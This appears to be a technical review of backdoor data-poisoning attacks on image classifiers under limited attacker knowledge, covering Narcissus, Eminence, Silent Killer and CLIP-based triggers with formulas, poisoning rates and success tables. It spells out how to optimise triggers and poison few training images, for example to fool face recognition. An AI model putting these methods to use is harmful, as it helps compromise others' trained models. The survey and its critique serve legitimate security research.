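This attack transferred much better than Sleeper Agent did from a single network, and it did not require retraining the substitute. Its success still depended heavily on the choice of substitute. Against a ResNet-18 victim, it succeeded more than twice as often with VGG11 as the substitute as with MobileNetV2. With MobileNetV2, it did worse than Sleeper Agent did with four networks.

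The comparison with Sleeper Agent is also somewhat uneven. Lederer and colleagues took its black-box figures from the earlier paper, whose victim models had a benign accuracy of 88 to 92 percent on CIFAR-10. Their own victim models reached 82 to 86 percent, so the two sets of networks probably differed in training as well as in the attack they faced.

Silent Killer assumes that the attacker has the victim's whole training set, which it describes as standard. The attack is therefore black-box but not data-constrained. Networks trained on the same images may well share weaknesses, so the experiments do not show how well the attack would transfer from a substitute trained on different images. An attacker without the victim's data could use a public model such as CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space, but the experiments do not test this.

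### Eminence and ambiguous boundaries

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, claim that their attack, Eminence, needs far less poisoned data and almost no knowledge of the victim model. They base the attack on an account of where a classifier is easiest to change.

Just before its final layer, a network has turned each image into a list of numbers called features. Images of the same class form a cluster, and the average of their features is the cluster's centre. Between the centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of two classes lies a thin band of features $z$ that satisfy

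$$\left|\left\langle z-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2},\ \mu_1-\mu_2\right\rangle\right|\le\varepsilon$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The quantity between the bars equals half the difference between the squared distances from $z$ to the two centres, so a small value means $z$ is about equally far from both. Few ordinary images fall into this band, so a handful of poisoned ones can move the boundary there without affecting many correct answers.

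Eminence blends a pattern into the image with the formula that Chen and colleagues used, but the attacker first optimises the pattern on a substitute model so that triggered images from all classes have similar features. The optimisation does not target any particular class, and Feng and colleagues argue that the mixture of classes tends to leave the resulting cluster in the ambiguous region between them. The attacker then poisons a few training images. Once the victim model has learned to give the cluster the target label, other triggered images should receive it too.

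The paper proves, under several assumptions, that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of poisoned images grows. One is that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the trained weights, which the paper calls a strong assumption and which is not generally true of deep networks. The proof also assumes that poisoned images act independently and that each one moves the boundary the right way on average. Because that last assumption presupposes much of what an attacker would want to find out, the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

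Feng and colleagues define three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and data from the same distribution. A gray-box attacker knows the task and the kind of data but not the exact architecture. In the paper's prose definition, a black-box attacker has no direct knowledge of the victim's task, model or data and relies on public models and synthetic data.

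The poisoning rate was 0.01 percent at all three levels, or five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The table gives the range of attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for three convolutional networks and three transformers. The other experiments so far used convolutional networks. Transformers are a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles.

| Attacker | Convolutional, dirty-label | Convolutional, clean-label | Transformer, dirty-label | Transformer, clean-label |
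|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.4–99.9% | 94.3–99.8% | 98.5–99.9% | 93.8–97.3% |
| Gray-box | 99.9–100% | 96.2–100% | 93.5–97.4% | 90.2–91.2% |
| Black-box | 99.9% | 99.0–100% | 92.4–96.6% | 88.1–90.2% |

On transformers, the black-box attack's success rate was a few percentage points lower than the white-box attack's. It was no lower on convolutional networks, where the black-box clean-label attack did slightly better than the white-box one. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have more classes, and the lowest black-box success rate on any of the three datasets was 87.4 percent. At the same poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Eminence reached 99.0 percent and the next best attack, Narcissus, reached 39.1 percent.

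The paper's claim that benign accuracy falls by less than 0.5 percent does not match its own figures, in which convolutional networks on TinyImageNet lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the attacker would have poisoned only about ten of that dataset's 100,000 images, and it is hard to see how so few could lower accuracy that much.

It is also unclear whether the black-box attacker lacked the victim's data. The formal definition appears to give both gray-box and black-box attackers data from the victim's distribution, but this could be a typo, because a single stroke through a symbol would reverse the meaning. The description of the experiments doesn't resolve this. It explains the black-box case only as a mismatch between the attacker's and victim's architectures and mentions no separate dataset for the attacker.

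Some indirect evidence suggests that the data did differ. In the transformer tests, gray-box and black-box attackers both used a ResNet-34 substitute but got different results, so something other than the substitute's architecture must have changed, though it may just have been random variation between runs.

Another experiment varied the number of images used to optimise the trigger. A sample equal to 5 percent of the training set gave success rates of about 90 to 92 percent, and samples of 15 to 20 percent gave at least 99.5 percent. An attacker can apparently optimise the trigger with a small sample, but these percentages exclude the data already used to train the substitute. The experiments are good evidence that Eminence works without knowledge of the victim's architecture, but much weaker evidence that it works without data similar to the victim's.

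### What it costs not to know the victim

The attack that transfers worst uses real objects as triggers. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) studies victims who take a network that others pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own pictures. The attacker can read the training set, knows the architecture and has photographs of the source class with the trigger object. As in Sleeper Agent, the poisoned images keep their labels and do not contain the trigger.

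Gradient alignment made a ResNet-18 classify cats photographed with a tennis ball as koalas 75 percent of the time, using only 27 altered but correctly labelled pictures of koalas. Adding real photographs of cats with tennis balls to the training set, falsely labelled as koalas, worked 73 percent of the time, so optimising the alterations made up for the lack of false labels.

The attack almost never worked when the victim's architecture differed from the substitute's. In a test with twice the share of koala pictures poisoned, images made on ResNet-18 worked 81.5 percent of the time on another ResNet-18, but at most 0.4 percent of the time on MobileNetV2, VGG11 and a small transformer. Poison made on all four architectures together worked on 87 to 94 percent of triggered images for the three convolutional networks and 37 percent for the transformer. This would help an attacker who can list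 the likely architectures, but the victim's was always one of the four, so the test doesn't show whether the poison works on an architecture the attacker left out.

The contrast with Silent Killer and Eminence probably has to do with the trigger. Those attacks optimise the trigger to exploit weaknesses that networks may share, and their poisoned images contain the trigger or start from it. In Sleeper Agent and the attack by Dao and colleagues, the trigger is fixed in advance and absent from the training data. Only the substitute's gradients link the poison to the trigger, so a victim model with very different gradients may never learn the trigger.

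Using fewer poisoned images makes the problem worse. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, tested Sleeper Agent with 50 poisoned images instead of 500. The attack worked 29 percent of the time on ResNet-18, the substitute's architecture, but only 9 percent on MobileNetV2 and 11 percent on VGG11.

Their own method uses an image generator to create better starting pictures, and training the generator requires most or all of the training set. The method raised success to 48 percent on ResNet-18 and 40 percent on the closely related ResNet-34, but reached only 13 percent on the other two networks. An attacker who guesses the right family of networks may therefore keep most of the benefit.

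Changes to the training procedure can matter as much as changes to the architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two older clean-label attacks that target a single test image and use no trigger. When the victims used standard training practices such as randomly flipping and cropping the images, the success rate fell from 92 to 51 percent for one attack and from 88 to 19 percent for the other.

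Gradient alignment withstands flips and crops better, because the attacker can apply the same random changes while making the poison. It is less effective against changes that the attacker has not imitated. Sleeper Agent's success rate with 500 images fell from 85 to 70 percent when the victim used mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and to 53 percent when the victim trained on adversarial examples. Mixup cut the success rate of the generator-based attack with 50 images from 48 to 24 percent. Silent Killer still had a 94 percent success rate against mixup.

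A substitute model can differ from the victim even when the two share an architecture. Dao and colleagues attribute part of this gap to randomness in training and to settings such as batch size and learning rate. To reduce it, they save the substitute's weights at many points during training and optimise the poison against all of them. When the attacker knew the victim's architecture, this and other changes raised the success rate with the tennis ball to 74 percent, from 63 percent for Sleeper Agent.

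## Attacking with examples of one class only

The attacker in Silent Killer has the victim's whole training set, but many people who contribute data see only their own part of it. For example, a company building a face recognition system may ask each user for photographs of their own face. A dishonest user then has pictures of only one person. Submitting them under a false label would be risky, because the company knows whose face to expect.

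*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2022) presents a clean-label attack for someone in this position. The attacker has examples of the target class and knows the general task, such as recognising faces. They can also collect related public images whose classes do not overlap with the victim's, such as photographs of strangers.

The attack is black-box because the attacker knows neither the victim's model nor its training procedure. It is also data-constrained because the attacker can read and alter only the images in one class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10 and half a percent of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

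In the face recognition example, the target class is the dishonest user's own identity. If the attack works, the system misidentifies anyone whose picture carries the trigger as that user. The user could let other people in under the user's name but could not pass for a senior colleague, which was the goal of the insider Chen and colleagues imagined.

### Why earlier attacks needed every class

Earlier clean-label attacks depend on knowing how the target class differs from the others. Turner and colleagues made target-class images harder to recognise, which required a network that had also learned the other classes. The hidden trigger attack, Sleeper Agent and Silent Killer all need images from the source class, which the dishonest user does not have.

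An attacker with only one class could add an arbitrary trigger to some of their own pictures. Zeng and colleagues tried this with 25 CIFAR-10 images. A BadNets patch worked 2.6 percent of the time and a blended pattern 1.4 percent. With false labels, the same triggers worked 88 and 78 percent of the time.

The researchers blame the arbitrary choice of trigger, so they set out to find one that suits the target class.

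### A trigger that points into the class

The attacker first trains a substitute model on the public images to teach it general visual features, then trains it for five more passes on the target-class examples alone. Training on both sets together works about as well, but the attacker would have to repeat all the training for each new target class.

Next, the attacker uses the substitute, $f_{\text{sub}}$, to compute the trigger $\delta^*$:

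$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \sum_{(x,t)\in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sub}}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of target-class examples, $t$ is their correct label and $\Delta$ is the set of triggers the attacker allows. In the main tests, a trigger could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker starts with a blank pattern and adjusts it a thousand times. Each time, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of target-class images with respect to the pattern, changes the pattern in the direction that reduces the loss, and clips any change beyond the limit.

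This perturbation makes the substitute more confident in the right answer, unlike the one in Silent Killer. Suppose the substitute gives a photograph of a bird an 80 percent probability of being a bird. The standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 0.22. A pattern that raises the probability to 98 percent reduces the loss to about 0.02. The attacker looks for a single pattern that lowers the loss for bird pictures in general.

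Each class can be pictured as a cloud of points. The shortest way to get a frog classified as a bird is to push it just over the boundary between the two clouds. The direction of that push depends on where the frogs are and where a particular network's boundary lies, and the attacker knows neither. A pattern that moves birds deeper into their own cloud depends mainly on the birds, which the attacker has. Zeng and colleagues argue that such a trigger should therefore transfer to a network trained on classes the attacker has never seen.

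The other classes still matter somewhat, because a classifier can only become more confident in "bird" by becoming less confident in other labels, which the public images provide. The geometric argument is informal, and the researchers leave a theoretical explanation of the attack's strength to future work.

Finally, the attacker adds the trigger to a few randomly chosen target-class pictures and submits them with their correct labels. As in Chen and colleagues' blended attacks, the trigger can be stronger after training, and here the attacker makes it three times as strong. A pixel with a value of 100 stays between 84 and 116 in the poisoned pictures but can range from 52 to 148 in the attack.

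### Results on three datasets

The main tests used ResNet-18 as both the substitute and the victim model. PubFig contains photographs of 83 public figures, CelebA is a larger collection of celebrity faces, and Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects and animals. The results are averages over three runs.

| Victim's data | Public images | Target class | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy | Accuracy without poisoning |
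|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | bird | 25 | 0.05% | 97.36% | 95.20% | 95.59% |
| PubFig | CelebA | Miley Cyrus | 3 | 0.024% | 99.89% | 93.28% | 93.64% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Caltech-256 | bullfrog | 50 | 0.05% | 85.81% | 64.65% | 64.82% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded only 1.72 percent of the time with the same number of poisoned images, even though its attacker knew the full training set. The hidden trigger attack reached 2.51 percent and Sleeper Agent 4 percent, counting only images from a single source class. Even the dirty-label versions of the BadNets and blended attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time.

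These comparisons test the attacks with very little poison, but the earlier researchers had designed theirs for larger amounts. Sleeper Agent succeeded only 6 percent of the time with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images instead of its usual 500.

The abstract of *Narcissus* (2023) gives the poisoning rate as less than 0.5 percent of the target class and 0.05 percent of the training set. That roughly matches the CIFAR-10 test, where the attacker altered 25 of 5,000 bird images. The share of the target class was much higher in the Tiny-ImageNet test, where the attacker altered a tenth of the bullfrog images, because that dataset has only 500 training images per class.

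Poisoning much of one class can give the attack away if the model then does badly on that class. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on clean images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch, the blended pattern and Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time only when about 70 percent of the bird images were poisoned. Accuracy on clean bird images then fell from 94 to about 85 percent, but with Narcissus it stayed at 94 percent. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) found that Narcissus was the hardest case for methods that try to identify the target class after an attack.

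Zeng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.44 percent on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that nearly all of the attack's success came from the poisoning. The attack also depended on the trigger's strength, succeeding about 31 percent of the time when the researchers limited pixel changes in the poisoned images to 2 out of 255.

### Unknown architectures

Zeng and colleagues also tested every combination of substitute and victim model across three architectures on CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images each time. Each row below is a victim, and each column is the substitute the attacker used.

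| Victim | GoogLeNet substitute | ResNet-18 substitute | EfficientNet-B0 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.50% | 97.36% | 82.05% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 99.55% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 100% | 99.97% | 87.82% |

The lowest figure, 82 percent, is far above the 32 percent that Silent Killer reached with its worst pair of architectures. Matching the substitute's architecture to the victim's did not always help. A GoogLeNet substitute worked better against a ResNet-18 victim than a ResNet-18 substitute did.

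GoogLeNet was also the most accurate of the three at ordinary classification. The researchers suggest that an accurate substitute captures what distinguishes the target class and so gives a better trigger. They advise choosing the most advanced architecture for the task, but three networks are little evidence for a general rule. All three are convolutional, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

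### A trigger on a phone screen

For a physical version of the attack, Zeng and colleagues confined the trigger to an 8-by-8-pixel square in Tiny-ImageNet's 64-by-64-pixel images. While optimising it, they randomly changed its position, angle and colours to imitate what a camera might record.

They then added the square to 50 training pictures of bullfrogs, at random positions and angles, and trained a ResNet-18. For comparison, they trained two other models, one with a white square and one with a square of random noise. They displayed each trigger on a phone and filmed the scene. Only the optimised square caused its model to predict "bullfrog".

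The evidence for the physical attack is a video demonstration with no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The square also makes the poisoned pictures easier to spot. Dao and colleagues call such patches conspicuous and say their own attack, which uses natural objects, is stealthier, but it requires far more knowledge of the victim.

### Later tests of the attack

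Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025) had less success with Narcissus in *Wicked Oddities*. They also poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images and attacked a ResNet-18, but the attack worked only 56 percent of the time. It worked 90 percent of the time when they poisoned images that were hard to learn and 13 percent when they poisoned easy ones. The success of an attack with 25 randomly chosen images may therefore depend on which images are drawn.

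In *PUREVQ-GAN*, Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10 and measured an average attack success rate of 44 percent before applying any defence. The rate varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figure: the attack succeeded 0.53 percent of the time with 20 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers limited pixel changes to 10 out of 255 and did not strengthen the trigger when attacking the trained model, which probably explains part of the gap. In a separate comparison using each attack's published settings, Narcissus succeeded only 50 percent of the time, even with 500 images.

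The choice of target class may also matter. Zeng and colleagues used a single target class for each dataset, "bird" for CIFAR-10, while Yang, Huang and colleagues mostly used "airplane". Narcissus reached 39 percent with just five images in Feng and colleagues' tests, so the number of images alone does not explain the differences between studies. The original 97 percent is what the attack can achieve under favourable conditions.

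### What "limited information" includes

Much of the attack's success comes from the public images. When Zeng and colleagues trained the substitute on Tiny-ImageNet alone and used bird pictures from CIFAR-10 only to optimise the trigger, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 86 percent of the time. Training the substitute for five further passes on those birds raised success to 97 percent, but fifteen lowered it to 84 percent. The researchers think that a substitute trained too long on the target class is already so confident about it that optimising the trigger achieves little. An attacker could not find the best number of passes by testing the victim's model, but the attack succeeded at least 70 percent of the time with all 20 combinations of training and optimisation lengths that the researchers tried.

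The public images were also quite similar to the victim's. In the PubFig test, both sets were celebrity faces. Zeng and colleagues state that the classes never overlapped, but Tiny-ImageNet's standard list includes albatrosses, geese and king penguins, and Caltech-256 has a class of frogs. Unless the researchers removed these, the substitutes had learned something about birds and frogs before training on the target class.

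Someone contributing medical scans or pictures of machine parts might find nothing so similar. Nguyen and colleagues offer indirect evidence that similarity matters. They used Tiny-ImageNet for a different purpose, to help choose which target-class images to poison. In one test on CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate of a simple wave-shaped trigger from 61 to 81 percent. On traffic signs, which look much less like Tiny-ImageNet's pictures, the rate stayed at about 48 percent.

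The attacker also needs enough examples of the target class. A user who supplies every photograph under their own name has the whole class, but someone who is one of many contributors of bird pictures has only a few. Zeng and colleagues conclude that knowing a portion of the class is enough, but their tests of individual design choices did not vary the number of target-class examples. They varied the architecture, the trigger's strength and the lengths of training and optimisation.

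Except in the physical version, the attacker must also edit an image before it reaches the model. This is easy on a website that accepts uploads but hard at a door with a camera. The face recognition test used digital edits and the physical test used bullfrogs, so neither shows that the attack would work for a person standing in front of a door camera.

### Whether the trigger has to suit the class

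Yang, Huang and colleagues showed that a one-class attacker may need neither a substitute model nor public images. Their attacker has target-class pictures to alter and knows only that the task involves natural photographs. Neighbouring pixels in such photographs tend to be similar, so the researchers derived a fixed pattern that breaks this regularity as strongly as possible. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 96 percent of the time on a ResNet-18. Unpoisoned models gave the target label to at most 5 percent of images with the pattern.

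The attack also has limits. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, it succeeded 84 percent of the time, but only after the researchers had poisoned 40 percent of the target class. Of two transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, one output the target label 50 percent of the time and the other 36 percent.

This result challenges the explanation behind Narcissus. The pattern was the same for every target class and averaged 93 percent across all ten classes in CIFAR-10, so it can hardly have been a characteristic feature of each one. A trigger may only need to stand out from the normal variation between pictures. The Narcissus trigger might work partly for the same reason, since Zeng and colleagues found that it contains a lot of fine-grained noise rarely found in natural photographs.

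Another of their experiments suggests that optimising the trigger for the target class still helps. They restricted the trigger to smooth patterns, which removed most of the fine noise, and poisoned 400 CIFAR-10 images. The optimised trigger succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for an earlier smooth trigger, also used with correct labels. Suiting the target class therefore seems to be only one of the ways to make a trigger easy to learn.

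## Attacking with few examples, few classes or images from another source

An attacker may have pictures from only one class, only a few pictures of every class, or many pictures that look unlike the rest of the victim's collection. Li, Sun and colleagues tested how much each of these limitations weakens an attack and how a public model can compensate.

The paper considers victims who combine data from many sources instead of downloading one dataset. Its example of a model that needs many sources is Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 5 billion image-caption pairs. An attacker might run only one of the thousands of websites that supply such a model's training data.

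### Three kinds of shortage

Suppose a company collects 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object from 20 suppliers, each of whom sends a random mix of 2,500. A dishonest supplier has about 250 photographs of each kind. This attacker is number-constrained, because the accessible set $D'$ has the same make-up as the full training set $D$ but is smaller.

If the company instead assigns each supplier certain kinds of object, the dishonest supplier is class-constrained and may have images of only frogs, or only frogs and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues give plant species as a realistic example, since a local supplier may be the only source for a species that grows in one region.

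Class-constrained attacks have two extreme forms. In a clean-label single-class attack, such as Narcissus, the attacker has images from only the target class and keeps their correct labels. In a dirty-label single-class attack, the attacker has images from only one non-target class and gives the poisoned images the target label, for example labeling frogs "airplane".

A domain-constrained attacker has images from a different kind of source than the victim's. For example, the victim may be classifying CIFAR-10 images while the attacker has images from ImageNet. The paper measures the severity of this constraint by the "domain rate", the share of poisoned images that come from the victim's usual kind of data. At a domain rate of 0.25, 250 of 1,000 poisoned images resemble the victim's other images, and at a rate of zero, none do.

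### How much success falls

Li, Sun and colleagues first tested three existing triggers on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 as the victim model: a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, a photograph blended into each image at a ratio of 0.15, and a universal adversarial perturbation. They computed the perturbation on a clean model trained on the whole dataset, which a data-constrained attacker would not have, so its results are a best case. They ran each test five times and plotted the averages without printing the values, so the results mainly show directions and rankings.

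When the researchers poisoned fewer images, the attack success rate fell sharply, especially with the blended trigger. It fell less with the perturbation. In the class test, they always poisoned 1,000 images, and success fell as they drew those images from fewer classes. The blended trigger's success rate was particularly low when all the poisoned images came from one class other than the target. In the domain test, success fell as more of the poisoned images came from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10.

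The test that limits the number of examples mostly measures the effect of a lower poisoning rate, which would weaken an attacker with full access just as much. A patch or a blended photograph is fixed in advance, so seeing more of the data would not improve it. The supplier with 2,500 pictures could poison 500 of them, or 1 percent of the company's 50,000-picture dataset, and do about as well with a patch as an attacker who could see all of it.

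In the number test, the researchers gave the perturbation attacker a clean model trained on the full dataset, so the test doesn't measure what an attacker loses by being unable to train one.

The class test is better evidence than the domain test that narrow access weakens an attack. In the class test, the poisoning rate stayed at 2 percent, so only the variety of the poisoned images changed. The domain test also changed their make-up.

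### Entanglement

Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in attack success to "entanglement", meaning that the network uses both the trigger and the ordinary content of a poisoned image to decide its label. The attacker wants the network to respond to the trigger alone.

For example, a network might add up points for "airplane" and give that label when the total exceeds 1. If the attacker poisons only frog images, training could give 0.6 points for looking like a frog and 0.6 for the trigger. Triggered frogs then score 1.2 and get the airplane label, while ordinary frogs score 0.6 and do not. The network fits its training data perfectly, but a triggered truck also scores only 0.6, so the attack fails on trucks. If the attacker had poisoned truck images too, training would have had to make the trigger work on them.

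In the clean-label version, the poisoned images are airplanes. Airplanes without the trigger already have to score more than 1, so little in training pushes the model to give the trigger any points. The paper describes this as competition between ordinary features and trigger features.

The paper supports its explanation with three observations. One is that the patch and the blended photograph do about equally well with unrestricted data, but the patch does much better when data are constrained. The researchers argue that a blended photograph has features similar to those of ordinary images, so the network has more trouble telling them apart. This is plausible and fits the later success of the fixed pattern that Yang, Huang and colleagues designed to look unlike any natural photograph. However, the patch and the photograph also differ in size, position and contrast. These differences could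 make the patch a stronger trigger regardless of resemblance, and unrestricted data could hide that advantage if both attacks nearly always succeed there.

At the same poisoning rate, number-constrained attacks worked best, followed by dirty-label single-class attacks and then clean-label ones. This order follows from the toy calculation. In a number-constrained attack, the poisoned images show the same mix of objects as the images the attacker will later submit. Poisoned images from a single class lack that mix, and if that class is the target, their labels are already correct, so the network doesn't need the trigger to learn them. But the same order would also follow from any account in which a network learns no more than its training examples require, so it doesn't show that ordinary features and trigger features are mixed together inside the network.

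The remaining evidence comes from Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's decision. The researchers applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a BadNets-style patch as the trigger. The maps differed substantially between poisoned images with the same trigger, although a network that relied only on the patch should produce similar maps. This suggests that the content of the image still affected the decision. It is weaker evidence about why data constraints weaken attacks, since the maps would also have to differ more as the attacker's data became narrower.

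*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give related inputs similar representations. In supervised attacks, the network tended to learn its normal task and the backdoor independently. The two were deeply intertwined only in contrastive attacks. This seems to conflict with entanglement, since all the victims in Li, Sun and colleagues' main tests are supervised classifiers.

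The findings may still be compatible. A network could learn the backdoor separately from ordinary content when the poisoned images are varied, and tie it to that content when they all show frogs. In that case, entanglement would result from narrow data and would not be a general property of supervised backdoors.

A further result from Li, Sun and colleagues supports this. They poisoned 2 percent of CIFAR-10, either with images from outside the dataset or with images of a single wrong class. The outside images consistently worked better, even though that attacker had none of the victim's usual data. The researchers conclude that the diversity of the poisoned images also matters.

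### Using CLIP in place of the missing data

The attacks that weaken least at a low poisoning rate need a model trained on the victim's data. Li, Sun and colleagues replaced that model with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP's image and text encoders map their inputs to vectors in the same space, so an attacker who knows only the names of the victim's classes can use CLIP as a classifier by writing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a frog".

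To classify an image $x$, the attacker compares its representation $E_I(x)$ with the representation $E_T(p_j)$ of each caption $p_j$. The comparison uses cosine similarity, written here with angle brackets, which is higher when two lists point in similar directions. The share of the total similarity that goes to class $j$ out of $C$ classes is

$$f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)_j=\frac{\langle E_I(x),E_T(p_j)\rangle}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\langle E_I(x),E_T(p_i)\rangle}$$

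With three classes, a frog picture might have similarities of 0.30 to the frog caption, 0.20 to the truck caption and 0.10 to the airplane caption. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives shares of 50, 33 and 17 percent.

**Erasing ordinary features.** The method that the paper calls CLIP-based clean feature erasing makes the content of each poisoned image harder to recognise. For every image $x_i$, the attacker computes separate noise $\delta_i$:

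$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i+\delta),\,y_m\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel, to 8 out of 255 in the main tests, and $y_m$ is a desired output that does not favour the image's own class. In the frog example, noise that made all three similarities equal would give each class a third of the total, so CLIP would no longer favour the frog class. The attacker makes 50 small adjustments to the noise and then adds a trigger of any kind. Images submitted after training carry the trigger but not the noise.

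Turner and colleagues' attack had the same aim but needed a network trained on the victim's classes, whereas CLIP requires only the names.

**A universal perturbation.** The second method uses CLIP to compute the trigger itself:

$$\delta_{\text{uap}}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D'}L\big(f_{\text{CLIP}}(x+\delta),\,k\big)$$

The attacker looks for one pattern that makes CLIP assign all the accessible images to the target class $k$. In the frog example, a good pattern would raise CLIP's airplane share for frogs, trucks and anything else in $D'$. If $D'$ contains only the target class, the formula becomes the one for the Narcissus trigger, with CLIP as the substitute model.

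**A contrastive trigger.** The last method, contrastive feature augmentation, produces a trigger that does not depend on the target class. The attacker takes two different images, $x$ and $x_1$, adds the same pattern $\delta$ to both and minimises

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac{\langle E_I(x+\delta),\,E_I(x_1+\delta)\rangle}{\langle E_I(x+\delta),\,E_I(x)\rangle}$$

The top of the fraction is the similarity between two triggered images, and the bottom is the similarity between a triggered image and its own clean version. Suppose these start at 0.6 and 0.8, for a loss of −0.75. If a better pattern changes them to 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to −1.8. CLIP's features for the triggered frog are now closer to those for a triggered truck than to those for the original frog. A victim network with similar features should learn the trigger easily with any label. The attacker can reuse the trigger for several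 targets, but would have to recompute the universal perturbation for each one.

Eminence, the attack by Feng and colleagues, relies on a similar idea but optimises its pattern on other substitute models.

None of the three methods takes much computation. On one A100, a powerful graphics processor, preparing 500 images with the universal perturbation and the erasing noise took 2.1 minutes, and preparing 2,000 took 7.9 minutes.

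### Results on ordinary photographs

The main tests used three victim networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) and repeated each attack five times. The baselines were the patch and the blended photograph. The attack success rates in the number-constrained attack on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16 were as follows:

| Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch | 0.878 |
| Blended photograph | 0.825 |
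| Universal perturbation from CLIP | 0.984 |
| Contrastive trigger from CLIP | 0.988 |

The contrastive trigger succeeded 11 percentage points more often than the patch and cut failures by about 90 percent, from 12.2 percent of triggered images to 1.2 percent. Still, the patch worked almost nine times out of ten, and it needs no model, optimisation or knowledge of the class names.

The number of poisoned images differed from one constraint to another, so the main results can't show by themselves which constraint is hardest.

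| Victim's data | Number-constrained | Class-constrained | Domain-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 1,000 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 750 (1.5%) | 500 (1%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| ImageNet-50 | 453 (0.7%) | 1,296 (2%) | 1,296 (2%) |

ImageNet-50 consists of 50 classes drawn at random from ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the class-constrained attacker poisoned a third fewer images than the number-constrained one, which could explain part of any difference in their success.

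In the single-class test on CIFAR-100, the attacker also poisoned all 500 training pictures in the class. An attacker who supplied only some of those pictures could have reached the same poisoning rate only by poisoning copies of the same picture.

The domain-constrained tests were fairly mild. All the outside images came from ImageNet classes not in ImageNet-50, so when the victim trained on ImageNet-50, the attacker's images showed different subjects but came from the same large collection. The CIFAR tests changed the source more, though CIFAR and ImageNet both contain everyday photographs. An attacker with drawings or X-rays might be much less successful.

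### What a gain of 187 percent means

The erasing noise produced the paper's most striking results in the clean-label single-class attack on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16. It improved the attack's success by 187 percent with the patch, 150 percent with the blended photograph, 110 percent with the universal perturbation and 229 percent with the contrastive trigger.

These are relative gains, and the paper shows the underlying success rates only in a chart. An increase of 187 percent could raise an attack's success rate from 2 percent to 5.7 percent, which would still be a failure, or from 30 percent to 86 percent, which would make it dangerous.

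A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains imply that the patch started no higher than about 35 percent (100/2.87) and the contrastive trigger no higher than about 30 percent. The true starting rates were probably much lower. Li, Sun and colleagues list poor success in this setting, even with their own methods, among the limitations of their work.

Raising the limit on pixel changes from 8 to 16 out of 255 increased the success rate of clean-label attacks by more than 500 percent in some cases. Since a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, those attacks must have started below about 17 percent. The researchers consider the loss of stealth a minor trade-off.

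The clean-label results are weak compared with the 97 percent that Narcissus reached on CIFAR-10 with a nearly identical formula. Narcissus made larger pixel changes, strengthened the trigger after training and used a substitute model trained on the target class. Any of these differences, or the difference between the datasets, could explain the gap.

Erasing usually helped the other attacks too, but in the domain-constrained attack on CIFAR-100 with MobileNet-V2, both CLIP triggers did slightly better without it.

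These results are stronger evidence for entanglement than the three observations, because the researchers changed the ordinary features directly and kept the same trigger. They also suggest that the problem isn't specific to narrow data, because erasing also improved number-constrained attacks, where the poisoned images already had the same mix of objects as the rest of the dataset.

### Side effects and other checks

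The attacks had little visible effect on benign accuracy, which averaged between 71.7 and 72.0 percent on CIFAR-100 for all four triggers, with and without erasing. However, the paper compares its methods with the patch and the blended photograph, not with an unpoisoned network, so these averages don't show how much poisoning reduced accuracy.

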